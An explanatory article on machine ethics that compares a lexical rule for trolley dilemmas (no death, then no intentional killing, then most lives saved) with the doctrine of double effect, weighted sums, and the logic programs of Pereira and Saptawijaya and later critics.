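# Ranking actions by no death, then no intentional killing, then most lives saved

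## The three-rank rule and how a lexical order works

The three-rank rule is a rule for choosing between actions when people may die. An agent, human or machine, first looks for an option in which nobody dies. If that does not settle the choice, it prefers an option that involves no intentional killing. If options are still tied, it takes the one that saves the most lives. Some researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy, try to write programs that make moral choices in this way, using a short list of considerations in a fixed order of importance.

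A lower consideration counts only when all the higher ones are tied. This is usually called a lexical (or lexicographic) order, after the way dictionaries order words. "Azure" comes before "bacon" because A comes before B, even though the second letter of "azure" comes after the second letter of "bacon".

To apply the rule, the agent needs three values for each option:

- *D* is 1 if anyone dies and 0 if nobody does.
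- *K* is 1 if the agent kills someone intentionally and 0 otherwise.
- *S* is the number of people the option saves.

Option *a* is better than option *b* if *D*(*a*) < *D*(*b*). If the two have the same *D*, *a* is better if *K*(*a*) < *K*(*b*). If they also have the same *K*, *a* is better if *S*(*a*) > *S*(*b*). When all three values match, the rule leaves the choice open. *D* and *K* are yes-or-no tests, so an option with one death and an option with a hundred both have *D* = 1, and the comparison moves on to intentional killing.

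### Bystander and Footbridge

The standard test cases come from the trolley problem. The English philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967 with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. She compared him with a judge who can prevent a bloody riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one death would prevent five, and Foot asked why most people would let the driver steer but would be appalled if the judge had the man executed. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, later gave the problem its name and many of its variants.

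*Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, by the computer scientists Pereira and Saptawijaya, describes the two variants that matter most for the rule. In both, a trolley is heading toward five people on the track. Its conductor has fainted, and the banks are too steep for the five to get off in time. In the Bystander case, Hank stands next to a switch that would turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill a man standing with his back turned. In the Footbridge case, there is no switch, but Ian is on a footbridge over the track and can shove the heavy man next to him into the trolley's path. The man's body would stop the trolley, and he would die. If Hank or Ian does nothing, the five die.

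| Option | Anyone dies (*D*) | Intentional killing (*K*) | Saved (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching (either case) | yes (1) | no (0) | 0 |
| Switching (Bystander) | yes (1) | no (0) | 5 |
| Shoving (Footbridge) | yes (1) | yes (1) | 5 |

Hank's two options tie on *D* because somebody dies whatever he does. They also tie on *K* because the man on the side track plays no part in Hank's plan. The rule therefore selects switching, which saves five lives, over not switching, which saves none. Ian's options also tie on *D*, but they differ on *K* because only shoving uses the man's body to stop the trolley. The rule therefore selects watching, regardless of the number of lives saved. If either man could have reached a working brake, braking would have had *D* = 0, and the rule would have selected it regardless of intentions.

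"Saved" in the table means people who would have died if the agent had done nothing. Counting deaths instead gives one for switching and five for watching, which puts the two in the same order. The two counts can rank options differently when an option both rescues many people and kills several others as a side effect. An option that rescues five people and kills four ranks higher by people saved than one that rescues three and kills nobody, but lower by deaths. Anyone who programs the rule therefore has to choose which count to use.

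### Killing, letting die and double effect

Two distinctions from moral philosophy are relevant to the *K* column, and the rule uses only one of them. It leaves out the distinction between killing and letting die. If Hank watches, he lets five people die; if he throws the switch, he kills one. Many philosophers think killing is worse even when fewer people die. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, a report on an online survey about automated cars, the philosopher Patrick Lin calls letting someone die a lesser evil than killing and says this is why inaction is acceptable in the trolley problem. If the middle rank were "do not kill", Hank would have to watch. The three-rank rule instead requires him to throw the switch, so anyone who accepts it disagrees with Lin about the Bystander case.

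The rule distinguishes between intended and foreseen harm. Under the rule, a killing is intentional if the death is the agent's aim or a means to an aim. In a side-effect killing, the agent foresees and causes the death but neither aims at it nor makes use of it. Hank knows that the man on the side track will die, so the death is not an accident. But Hank's plan would work just as well if that man heard the trolley and jumped clear, whereas Ian's plan would fail if the heavy man dodged his shove. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) makes the same distinction in cases where two people are on the main track and a third is either on the side track or within reach of a push. Switching is acceptable there because the third person's death is only a side effect of saving the two.

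The principle at work is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its usual form it permits an act with a harmful effect if the act meets four conditions:

- The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The harm is not the means by which the agent brings about the good.
- The good is weighty enough, in proportion to the harm, to justify causing it.

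Throwing a switch is a neutral act. Hank intends to save the five, the man's death does not help save them, and saving five lives is a serious reason to accept one death. Ian's act fails the condition about means. Pereira and Saptawijaya reduce the doctrine to one contrast, taken from the psychologist Marc Hauser, between harm that is a foreseen consequence of an act that leads to a greater good and harm that is an "intended means" to that good.

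The three-rank rule keeps only part of the doctrine of double effect. The middle rank covers the conditions about intention and means, and the last rank is a crude substitute for proportion. If flipping a switch would save six people but kill five as a side effect, the rule selects flipping it for the sake of one extra life. A defender of double effect could well reply that one life is not a proportionate reason for killing five. The rule also has no counterpart to the requirement that the act be neutral in itself, so a lie or a theft committed in the course of saving people would not affect the ranking.

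Double effect sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, and it permits Hank to throw the switch without requiring him to. The rule instead ranks the options, so an agent that follows it always throws the switch. People who think Hank may do either have a reason to accept double effect and reject the rule, even though the two agree on which acts are forbidden in these two cases.

### Lexical priority and its rivals

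Moral philosophers use the term "lexical order" mostly because of John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he put a principle of equal basic liberties strictly ahead of a principle about social and economic inequality, so a society may not give up some of its equal liberty for a higher income. With this kind of order, a theorist doesn't have to weigh the principles against each other. Rawls also saw that people must be able to satisfy the top principle, because otherwise the principles below it never apply. He gave the principle of utility as an example of what should not come first, since there is nearly always some way to increase utility a little further.

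His warning explains why the count of lives comes last in the three-rank rule. "Nobody dies" and "nobody is killed intentionally" are pass-or-fail tests, so options often tie on them. Ties on the number of lives saved are much rarer. If that number came first, Ian would have to shove the heavy man, and the ban on intentional killing would matter only when two options saved exactly the same number of people.

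Programmers have adopted the idea. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) sorts an agent's values into numbered priority levels and ranks plans by going through these levels in order. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) describe a C program with a table of moral properties, each with a priority number: protection of life has 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, and truthfulness 50. To compare two actions, the program counts how many properties each one violates at every priority level, then goes down from the highest level until the counts differ. It chooses the action with fewer violations at that level. In their first example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth endangers a life and lying violates truthfulness, so the program chooses the lie, even though its code contains no rule that allows lying to save a life.

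Drechsler and Plump point out that the priority numbers give only an order. Changing the 100 to 91 would leave every verdict the same, because protection of life would still stand above avoiding serious harm at 90. Adding the numbers up as if they were weights would be a mistake. Suppose the lie also violated the person's autonomy. The sum would then be 50 + 70 = 120 for lying against 100 for endangering a life, and anyone who went by the sum would tell the attacker the truth. The program still chooses the lie, because the two actions already differ at level 100.

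This table has a gap that matters in the trolley cases. Each property is either violated or not, so one death violates protection of life as much as five do. Switching and watching would tie at 100 and again at 90, and none of the other properties obviously separates them. When two actions match at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide and that somebody must supply more information. Drechsler and Plump defend this by arguing that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of certainty. For Hank, though, the missing information is the number of people on each track, which the last rank of the three-rank rule provides.

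### Why large weights are not enough

A designer might prefer a weighted sum, which gives penalty points to each kind of harm and picks the option with the lowest total. For small cases, this can match the three-rank rule exactly. Suppose at most 10 people are ever at risk. An option gets 22 points if anyone dies, another 11 if it involves an intentional killing, and 1 for each death. The lower ranks can then never outweigh a higher one, because ten deaths add 10 points, which is less than the 11 for an intentional killing, and an intentional killing plus ten deaths adds 21, which is less than the 22 for anyone dying.

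Switching comes to 22 + 0 + 1 = 23, watching to 22 + 0 + 5 = 27 and shoving to 22 + 11 + 1 = 34. Hank should switch, because 23 is less than 27, and Ian should watch, because 27 is less than 34. The sum and the lexical order agree in both cases, but they disagree when the trolley threatens more people than the designer allowed for.

| People on the main track | Cost of switching | Cost of watching | Cost of shoving |
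|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| 12 | 23 | 34 | 34 |
| 13 | 23 | 35 | 34 |

With 13 people on the track, the same weights rank shoving the heavy man above watching. The lexical order still ranks watching higher, because the number of people on the track affects only the last comparison and Ian's case is decided before then.

A larger penalty for intentional killing only raises the number of people at which the ranking reverses. If *w* is that penalty and *n* is the number of people on the track, shoving has a total penalty of 22 + *w* + 1 and watching has 22 + *n*, so shoving ranks higher once *n* is greater than *w* + 1. If *w* is 1,000, the ranking reverses at 1,002 people, and if *w* is a million, it reverses at 1,000,002. No finite *w* prevents the reversal for every *n*. This follows from what mathematicians call the Archimedean property. In a number system that has it, no quantity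 is infinitely larger than another, so enough small amounts will exceed any large one.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach the same point from a different problem. They want a machine that never evades an instruction to shut down, however valuable its current task. If the value of obeying and the value of the task are added together, a valuable enough task will outweigh the instruction. To prevent that, the scale for obeying would have to be infinitely larger than the scale for the task. So they give up the Archimedean property and use lexicographic utilities, which are in effect lists of numbers compared from the top down. They also note that claims of lexical priority are common in ethical theories.

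A single number can still work if the penalty is not the same for every death. Suppose the first death adds 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so that the total stays below 1 however many people die. Suppose also that an intentional killing adds 1, and that 2 is added once if anyone dies at all. Shoving then has a penalty of 3.5, and watching has a penalty below 3 whether there are five people on the track or five million, so the order is right for any number. But the twentieth death adds only about one millionth to the penalty. A program that used these figures for anything beyond ranking outcomes known for certain, such as averaging over uncertain ones, would give almost no weight to most of the victims of a disaster.

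Whether the reversal at 13 people is a defect depends on what the designer believes. A designer who thinks the ban on intentional killing should give way at some number of deaths may welcome a weighted sum, because it contains such a number. But that number should be chosen for a reason, and in the example it is an accidental result of assuming there would be at most 10 people. A lexical order has no such number, so anyone who adopts it has to accept that saving any number of lives would not justify Ian's shove.

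### Where the rule comes from

The three-rank rule has no established name, and no known paper or book states all three ranks in this order. Its lower two ranks have a clear precedent in the trolley programs that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote between 2007 and 2009. Those programs work out the consequences of each option, delete every option that involves an intentional killing, and then rank the rest from fewest deaths to most. They do not first check for an option in which nobody dies.

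A group around Dresden later rebuilt the same cases in a different logic. *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality* (Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues, 2018) names Pereira and Saptawijaya's work as its inspiration but criticizes it for offering no general method for ethical dilemmas. In *Human Reasoning, Computational Logic, and Ethical Decision Making* (Deckert, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, 2019), one action is preferable to another if it kills fewer people, unless it is a direct and intentional killing. Their approach also has no separate test for "no death".

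Deleting an option is also stricter than ranking it low. If every option involved an intentional killing, a program that deletes such options would have none left to choose from. Under the three-rank rule, those options would tie on *K*, and the agent would then save as many people as it could.

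## Six trolley cases in the logic programs of 2007 to 2009

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote their trolley programs for ACORDA, a system for "prospective" logic programming. A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. A prospective program also derives what would happen under each decision available to the agent, then compares the results. In 2007 Pereira and Saptawijaya published code for Bystander and Footbridge. The longer version of 2009 has code for six cases, which they took from John Mikhail's research on how people make moral judgments.

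### How ACORDA reaches a decision

ACORDA gets from a description of the case to a decision in four steps:

1. It treats each decision open to the agent as a hypothesis, which logic programmers call an abducible.
2. It derives the consequences of each hypothesis. The result is an abductive stable model, a consistent set of statements that contains the hypothesis and everything the rules derive from it.
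3. An integrity constraint deletes every model that contains an intentional killing.
4. A preference rule compares the deaths in the remaining models and removes the worse ones.

ACORDA can adopt a hypothesis only if the program's rules produce an expectation for it in the situation and no expectation against it. A programmer could therefore add a locked switch to the Bystander case without changing the existing rules, by writing one new rule that blocks the hypothesis of throwing the switch.

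### The Bystander program

The table covers the main lines of the 2009 program for Hank's choice. The arrow `<-` means "if", and a capital letter such as `X` or `N` is a variable that can stand for any object or number.

| Line of code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `side_track.` | There is a side track. |
| `on_side(john).` | John is on the side track. |
| `human(john).` | John is a human being. |
| `expect(watching).` | Hank can watch. |
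| `train_straight <- consider(watching).` | If Hank watches, the trolley goes straight on. |
| `end(die(5)) <- train_straight.` | If the trolley goes straight on, the outcome is five deaths. |
| `expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track.` | Hank can throw the switch if there is a side track. |
| `turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch).` | If he throws it, the trolley turns. |
| `kill(1) <- human(X), on_side(X), turn_side.` | If the trolley turns and a human is on the side track, it kills one person. |
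| `end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N).` | The outcome is then that the five live and that Hank has killed *N* people, but not intentionally. |

The prefix `ni_` stands for "not intentional". Two further lines make the decisions exclusive, so that Hank cannot both watch and throw the switch.

The moral part of the program starts with `falsum <- not observed_end.` *Falsum* is Latin for "false", and a rule with this word on the left deletes any model in which the right-hand side holds. This rule deletes models that have no outcome, so ACORDA must follow every decision through to its end. The ban on intentional killing, `falsum <- intentional_killing.`, has the same form. Another line defines an intentional killing as any outcome that contains `i_kill`, the counterpart of `ni_kill`.

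Neither of Hank's models contains `i_kill`, so both survive. The preference rule then compares five deaths with one and removes watching.

### What makes Footbridge different

In the Footbridge program, John stands near Ian and is heavy. If Ian shoves something onto the track and it is heavy, it stops the trolley. One line covers the case in which the thing is not alive:

`end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- inanimate_object(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).`

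If the thing is a person, a different line applies:

`end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).`

The two lines have the same structure. Changing `inanimate_object(X)` to `human(X)` turns `ni_kill` into `i_kill`, and only this change makes the killing intentional. The program doesn't represent what Ian wants or plans. It uses the physical fact that a human body stops the trolley as a stand-in for Ian using the man as a means. The constraint rules out shoving, which leaves watching as the only model, so the preference rule has nothing to compare.

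The same pair of lines, with small changes, settles three other cases:

- **Man-in-front.** Oscar can turn the trolley onto a side track where a heavy rock will slow it down. A man called Jack is standing in front of the rock and will die. Because the rock slows the trolley, the program derives `ni_kill(1)`.
- **Drop Man.** Victor can throw a switch that drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path. The man's body stops the trolley, so the program derives `i_kill(1)`. Victor never touches him, but the verdict is the same as for Ian's shove.
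- **Collapse Bridge.** Walter can throw a switch that brings down a footbridge with a man on it. The bridge itself stops the trolley, and the program derives `ni_kill(1)`.

In the sixth case, Loop Track, a man is on a side track that leads back to the main one. The doctrines of double and triple effect give different results for this case, and the table shows the result under double effect.

| Case | What saves the five | Judgment of most people about the rescue | Left after the constraint | Final choice |
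|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | the trolley turns away | permissible | throwing the switch, watching | throwing the switch |
| Footbridge | a man's body | impermissible | watching | watching |
| Loop Track | a man's body | impermissible | watching | watching |
| Man-in-front | a rock | permissible | throwing the switch, watching | throwing the switch |
| Drop Man | a man's body | impermissible | watching | watching |
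| Collapse Bridge | the bridge | permissible | throwing the switch, watching | throwing the switch |

For Footbridge and Loop Track, the table shows the runs in which a man is the only heavy object available. Pereira and Saptawijaya also ran both cases with a rock.

The three-rank rule makes the same six choices, because somebody dies under every option in the table and so the first rank never separates them. Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude that their results match most people's judgments in experiments. But the question in each case was whether the rescue is permissible, and the constraint alone answers that correctly in all six. The preference rule also picks throwing the switch over watching. The people in those experiments may have thought that Hank was free to do either, so their judgments don't support that preference.

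### Ties and missing comparisons

In another short paper of 2007, Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, allow any number of people on the side track. They also write the preference rule more compactly, as two clauses that eliminate models. The first removes watching if a rescue would kill fewer people:

`elim([end(die(N))]) <- exists([end(save_men,ni_kill(K))]), N > K.`

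Here *N* is the number who die if Hank watches, and *K* is the number he kills by throwing the switch. The other clause removes the rescue when `N =< K` (*N* is less than or equal to *K*). With four people on the side track, *N* is 5 and *K* is 4, so Hank throws the switch. With five, *N* equals *K*, so that clause applies and Hank watches.

A lexical rule that counted deaths would leave this choice open. The program selects inaction only because the equals sign is in one clause and not the other. A designer who thinks killing is worse than letting die might want this tie-breaker, since it puts that distinction last in the order, where it can never increase the number of deaths. But Pereira and Saptawijaya don't argue for it, and moving the equals sign to the other clause would make Hank kill five people to save five.

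The two clauses also don't fully implement the third rank, because they compare watching with a rescue but never compare two rescues. Suppose Hank could send the trolley onto either of two side tracks, one with a single person on it and the other with three. Both rescues kill fewer than five, so the program would eliminate watching and keep both rescues, without ranking one death above three. This problem doesn't arise in any of the six cases, because each has at most one rescue that satisfies the constraint. Another clause, removing any rescue that kills more people than another available rescue, would fix it.

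### When every option breaks the constraint

A constraint can rule out every option, but this never happens in the six cases because the agent can always watch, and the programs never count watching as intentional killing.

*Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, by Saptawijaya and Pereira, describes a later program whose rules do sometimes leave no permitted action. In its story, a robot has to rescue a princess by defeating one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. The program rates the robot's survival prospects at 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja. Under a "utilitarian" rule, the robot fights only if the value is above 0.6, so it chooses the ninja. The princess then imposes a "Gandhi" rule against killing humans. No fight satisfies both rules, so the program finds no solution, and in the demonstration the robot abandons its mission. Finally, the princess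 adds a "knight" rule, which requires the robot to save her whatever the risk. The robot fights the spider and does not survive.

Under a lexical preference that ranked the ban on killing humans above the robot's own survival, the robot would instead have fought the spider as soon as the princess imposed the ban. A preference always selects at least one option from a finite set of options.

Which behaviour is safer depends on what happens when the program has no answer. A constraint may work better in a system that can stop and call a person, since an empty result is a clear warning that every option breaks a rule. A trolley case leaves no time for that, so returning nothing has the same effect as choosing to watch, even if the designer left watching out of the list of options.

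### The three ranks as weak constraints

Weak constraints closely fit the three-rank rule. They are part of answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which each answer set represents a possible solution. An ordinary constraint deletes solutions, but a weak constraint only penalizes them. Each weak constraint has a weight, which is the size of the penalty, and a level, which is its priority. The solver ranks solutions in lexical order. As *Computing Preferred Answer Sets by Meta-Interpretation in Answer Set Programming* explains, it minimizes the total penalty at the highest level first, and among the solutions that are best there it minimizes the penalty at the next level down.

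The following program is an illustration written for this purpose, not published code. It applies all three ranks to Hank's choice:

```
option(watching).       option(switching).
anyone_dies(watching).  anyone_dies(switching).
saved(watching,0).      saved(switching,5).

1 { choose(X) : option(X) } 1.

:~ choose(X), anyone_dies(X).          [1@3]
:~ choose(X), intentional_killing(X).  [1@2]
:~ choose(X), saved(X,S).              [5-S@1]
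```

The first three lines describe the case. The line with curly brackets is a choice rule, which makes the program choose exactly one option. The last three lines are the ranks. The notation `[1@3]` means a penalty of 1 at level 3, and `5-S` is the number of people in danger whom the option fails to save. For Footbridge, a programmer would replace switching with shoving and add the fact `intentional_killing(shoving)`. The penalties are then:

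| Option | Level 3 (anyone dies) | Level 2 (intentional killing) | Level 1 (not saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching (either case) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Switching (Bystander) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoving (Footbridge) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The solver therefore chooses switching for Hank and watching for Ian, as the rule does.

Changing `:~` to `:-` in the middle rank and removing the brackets at the end would turn this preference into a constraint like ACORDA's. The constraint would delete every option with an intentional killing. If watching were removed from the Footbridge version, the program with this constraint would have no answer set, whereas the version with weak constraints would choose shoving. The weak-constraint version would also report a penalty of 1 at level 2, so a designer could see that the chosen option involves an intentional killing and have the machine request help.

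Levels also avoid the problem with large fixed weights, where 13 people on the track were enough to reverse the order. *Computing Preferred Answer Sets by Meta-Interpretation in Answer Set Programming* shows that a single sum can reproduce the levels if each level's multiplier depends on the program's own weights. In the example, each of the three constraints applies at most once and with a weight of at most 5. Their sum can't exceed 15, so a multiplier of 16 is enough to put one level above another. With 13 people on the track, the largest weight is 13 and the multiplier rises to 3 × 13 + 1 = 40, so the ranking doesn't reverse.

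Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) also used weak constraints to rank moral and social norms, in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. In one dilemma, which goes back to Plato, somebody has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take a child to hospital. They put the duty to help the child at level 3 and the dinner at level 2, and the program derived only the duty to help. They also used the method to filter the moves of a program that plays a version of Pac-Man with added ethical rules. The method performed about as well as an earlier system based on a different logic, and they judged its results ethically preferable.

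### Who decides that a killing is intentional

The illustration's weakness is that someone has to enter the fact that shoving is an intentional killing, after which the verdict follows almost immediately. Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs do a little more, because in five of the six cases they check whether a human or an object stops the trolley. In Bystander, however, the programmer writes `ni_kill` directly into the line for the outcome.

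The test can also easily give a wrong result. If a programmer adds to Man-in-front the facts that Jack is heavy and that he, like the rock, is on the side track, the program derives that Jack slows the trolley. Since Jack is human, it then derives an intentional killing. The constraint rules out throwing the switch, so Oscar has to let five people die. But the rock would still slow the trolley if Jack were somewhere else, so Oscar doesn't need Jack's death any more than before.

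In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues focus largely on cases like this, in which more than one thing is sufficient for the result. They argue that most work in the field has no general way of establishing what caused what, and that the trolley problem hides this because it is so simple. In one of their examples, a hitman shoots a person on the track before the trolley turns. A program that only compares who is alive at the start and at the end will attribute that death to whoever threw the switch. ACORDA's Bystander program would make the same mistake unless the programmer removed the victim from the side track, since its rule for killing checks only that a human is there and that the trolley turns.

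In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) criticized existing systems for building the answers in, and wanted to move the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself". Their program represents a push, the resulting crash and the later crash that it prevents as separate events. For a Footbridge-like case, the program outputs these events, the causal links between them and the verdict that the push is impermissible.

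Deckert and colleagues apply their group's complaint about the lack of a general method to the book in which Pereira and Saptawijaya later collected their work, and also object that the book's approach has no connection to a theory of how people reason. Deckert and colleagues' own program for Bystander removes the man from the side track and tests whether changing the switch would still save the people on the main track. It would, so his death is a side effect. Their Footbridge program has no such test. It states as a fact that throwing the man off the bridge is an intentional and direct killing, although a general method should make such hand-written labels unnecessary.

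The most detailed criticism comes from Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, a master's thesis that examines a 2011 version of Pereira and Saptawijaya's Bystander program. Wright argues that they settle each case by how they encode it, so the program itself does no moral reasoning. Wright also objects that they report people's judgments as simply "permissible" or "impermissible" even where opinion was close to evenly split.

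Wright's other main objection is to double effect itself. Wright argues that machines that affect the public should follow law, and that law can only enforce outward conduct. Hank's legal position is the same whether he throws the switch to save the five, because he fears punishment, or because he enjoys turning trolleys. A principle that depends on his intention is therefore the wrong one to program.

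This applies to the doctrine more than to the code. ACORDA's programs contain nothing about Hank's motives, and a court could check whether a human body stopped the trolley. But without motives, the programs leave out part of what intentional killing means. If Hank threw the switch because he wanted the man on the side track dead, the killing would be intentional, but the program would still derive `ni_kill(1)`.

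The complaint about hand-written labels for intention is fair, but Wright's alternative also depends on a hand-written label, for killing. Wright's program uses legal definitions of murder and necessity. For Footbridge, it derives an obligation not to push the man. For the driver of the trolley, who must either turn and kill one or stay on course and kill five, it finds three incompatible answers, which Wright takes to reflect a real dilemma in the law. The results differ because Wright specified only in the driver's case that staying on course is a killing.

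Both programs, like any program, need someone to describe the case. For the ACORDA programs, that description already contains nearly all of the verdict, so their agreement with most people's judgments shows little more than that the logic can express double effect. LaCroix (2022) argues more generally in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that using dilemmas to validate decision algorithms misuses philosophers' thought experiments. His objection is especially strong here because Pereira and Saptawijaya knew the six verdicts before they wrote the rules.

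### Later work by Pereira and Saptawijaya

Saptawijaya and Pereira later described the two parts of the ACORDA programs using the dual-process model, a psychological theory that distinguishes quick reactions from slower deliberation. They compared the integrity constraint to an immediate refusal to use harm as a means, and the preference rule to a more deliberate weighing of welfare. They also went on to new systems, and the survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) lists two besides ACORDA, Probabilistic EPA and QUALM.

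Some of the later work deals with uncertainty about what an agent did. In one example, a jury has to decide whether someone on a footbridge shoved a man to his death on purpose, but nobody saw the shove. The program estimates the probability that it was intentional from evidence about whether the accused was running in a hurry and the bridge was slippery. It sets the threshold for guilt "beyond reasonable doubt" at 0.95, and new evidence can change the verdict.

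With QUALM, Saptawijaya and Pereira also addressed the problem of hand-written labels. The program uses a counterfactual to test whether the agent would still have reached the goal if the harm had not happened. If not, the harm was a means and the act is impermissible; otherwise, the harm was a side effect. This gives the right answer for Oscar's choice even if Jack is heavy, since the rock would still be there without him.

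Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) return to the ACORDA trolley cases, alongside the newer systems, in their book's chapter *Modeling morality using logic programming*. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* counts the counterfactual model among the first formal versions of double effect that a computer can run. It also argues that logic programming is not expressive enough for the subject, because such systems can quickly produce contradictions when they have to represent what an agent knows, believes or intends.

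## A rock on the footbridge and the rank of "no death"

In the six trolley cases somebody dies whatever the agent does, so the first rank, "no death", doesn't favor any option. Pereira and Saptawijaya also ran versions of Footbridge and Loop Track in which a heavy rock, instead of a man's body, can stop or slow the trolley. In these versions, the agent sometimes has an option in which nobody dies.

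### A man and a rock

Three extra facts put a rock on the footbridge:

```
stand_near(rock).
inanimate_object(rock).
heavy(rock).
```

The rules for shoving stay the same because they let Ian shove anything near him. The rule `kill(0) <- inanimate_object(X), on_track(X).` sets the number killed to zero when the object on the track is inanimate. Shoving the rock therefore leads to `end(save_men,ni_kill(0))`, in which the five live and Ian kills no one.

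If the man and the rock are both next to Ian, he can shove the man, shove the rock, or watch. The constraint rules out shoving the man. The preference rule then rules out watching, because five people die if he watches and none die if he shoves the rock. That leaves shoving the rock. The Loop Track version has two side tracks, with a man on the left one and a rock on the right one, and the program sends the trolley to the right.

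In another version, Ian has either a man or a rock next to him, but never both:

```
stand_near(john) <- not stand_near(rock).
stand_near(rock) <- not stand_near(john).
```

Each line puts either the man or the rock on the footbridge if the other is absent, so ACORDA works through both situations in one run. The answer should contain one decision for each. Ian should watch if he is next to the man and shove the rock if he is next to it.

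The general preference rule would get this wrong, because it compares models without checking that they belong to the same situation. Watching beside the man costs five lives and shoving the rock costs none, so the rule would remove watching beside the man, although Ian has no rock to shove in that situation. Pereira and Saptawijaya don't describe the problem in these terms, but they replace the general rule with one written for this version:

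`elim([end(die(N)),stand_near(rock)]).`

This removes any model in which people die while a rock is next to Ian. The table shows the reported results for all four versions.

| Version | Left after the constraint | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, man and rock | watching; shoving the rock | shoving the rock |
| Footbridge, man or rock | watching beside the man; watching beside the rock; shoving the rock | watching beside the man; shoving the rock |
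| Loop Track, man on the left and rock on the right | watching; switching to the right | switching to the right |
| Loop Track, man or rock on the only side track | watching with the man there; watching with the rock there; switching to the rock | watching with the man there; switching to the rock |

The added rule applies only to the rock. If Ian had a heavy crate instead, the program would accept watching beside the crate. If the rock were too light to stop the trolley, shoving it would have no outcome in the program, so the constraint against missing outcomes would delete the model in which he shoves it. The added rule would still delete watching beside the rock, and Ian would have no decision left. A better repair would keep the general rule and let it compare two models only if the same object is next to Ian in both.

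### When the first rank changes nothing

When a man and a rock are both on the footbridge, the program chooses the rock using only the ban on intentional killing and the count of deaths. It doesn't test whether nobody dies. Pereira and Saptawijaya don't discuss what a separate first rank for "no death" would add, because their programs don't have one. The proof and new test cases below are original reasoning, not published results.

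Let *N* be the number of people who die from any cause under an option, and suppose the option with the lowest *N* is best under the third rank. Let *a* and *b* be any two options.

- If somebody dies under both options, or nobody dies under either, they tie on *D*. The lower ranks decide, just as they would if the first rank did not exist.
- If nobody dies under *a* and somebody dies under *b*, the first rank prefers *a*. The lower ranks do too. Without a death there is no killing, so *K*(*a*) = 0. If *K*(*b*) = 1, *a* wins on the second rank. If *K*(*b*) = 0, the options tie there and *a* wins on the third, because *N*(*a*) = 0 and *N*(*b*) is at least 1.

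So removing the first rank leaves every pair of options in the same order and can never change the agent's choice.

The proof requires that *N* include every death, that *K* be 1 only if the agent actually kills someone, and that the agent know how each option will turn out. The last condition rarely holds outside thought experiments. Benavoli and colleagues note, for example, that driving a car always carries some probability of killing somebody.

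ACORDA's constraint can violate the condition on *K*. Suppose the heavy man wears armour that would keep him alive when the trolley hits him. A programmer could record this by giving him `kill(0)` instead of `kill(1)`. A human would still stop the trolley, so the program would derive `i_kill(0)`, an intentional killing of zero people. The constraint deletes every outcome containing `i_kill`, whatever the number, so Ian would have to let five people die rather than push a man who would survive. The programmer could prevent this mistake by checking for a death-free option before applying the constraint, or by limiting the constraint to numbers above zero.

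### Counting the people rescued

The third rank, "saves the most lives", can also mean counting only the people an option rescues. The first rank then does affect the choice. Suppose Ian is next to both the man and the rock, and can also pull a lever that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill a different man.

| Option | Anyone dies (*D*) | Intentional killing (*K*) | Rescued (*S*) | All deaths (*N*) |
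|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shoving the rock | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pulling the lever | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Shoving the man | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Shoving the rock and pulling the lever tie on *K* and on *S*. Without the first rank, Ian could choose either, even though pulling the lever kills a man for no reason. The first rank breaks the tie in favour of the rock. If the third rank counted all deaths, it would be enough to break the tie the same way, because no one dies if Ian shoves the rock and one man dies if he pulls the lever.

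ACORDA's general preference rule counts deaths, but it would also fail to choose between the rock and the lever, because it never compares two rescues.

The first rank cannot always make up for a third rank that counts only rescues. Suppose a sixth person is lying so close to the trolley that nothing can save him. Somebody then dies under every option, so all four have *D* = 1. The rock and the lever tie again, and Ian is again permitted to kill the man on the side track, only because someone else will die whatever he does. Counting all deaths avoids this problem, since shoving the rock leads to one death and pulling the lever leads to two.

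The number of people killed as a side effect causes a similar problem. If Hank could turn the trolley onto a track with one person or a track with three, either choice would rescue five and have *D* = 1. A rule that counts rescues would leave him free to kill the three, because it puts avoiding the first death above everything else but gives no weight to the second and third. It's hard to think of a moral view that would support this.

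### "Cause no death"

A designer might try to solve the problem of the sixth person by having the first rank count only deaths that the agent causes. Ian doesn't cause the sixth person's death, so shoving the rock would pass this test and pulling the lever would fail it.

In Bystander, however, the same change can require Hank to let the five die, since throwing the switch causes a death and, on a common view of causing, watching does not. Watching is then the only option that passes the first rank, so Hank never compares the number of lives saved and would have to watch even if five thousand people were on the track.

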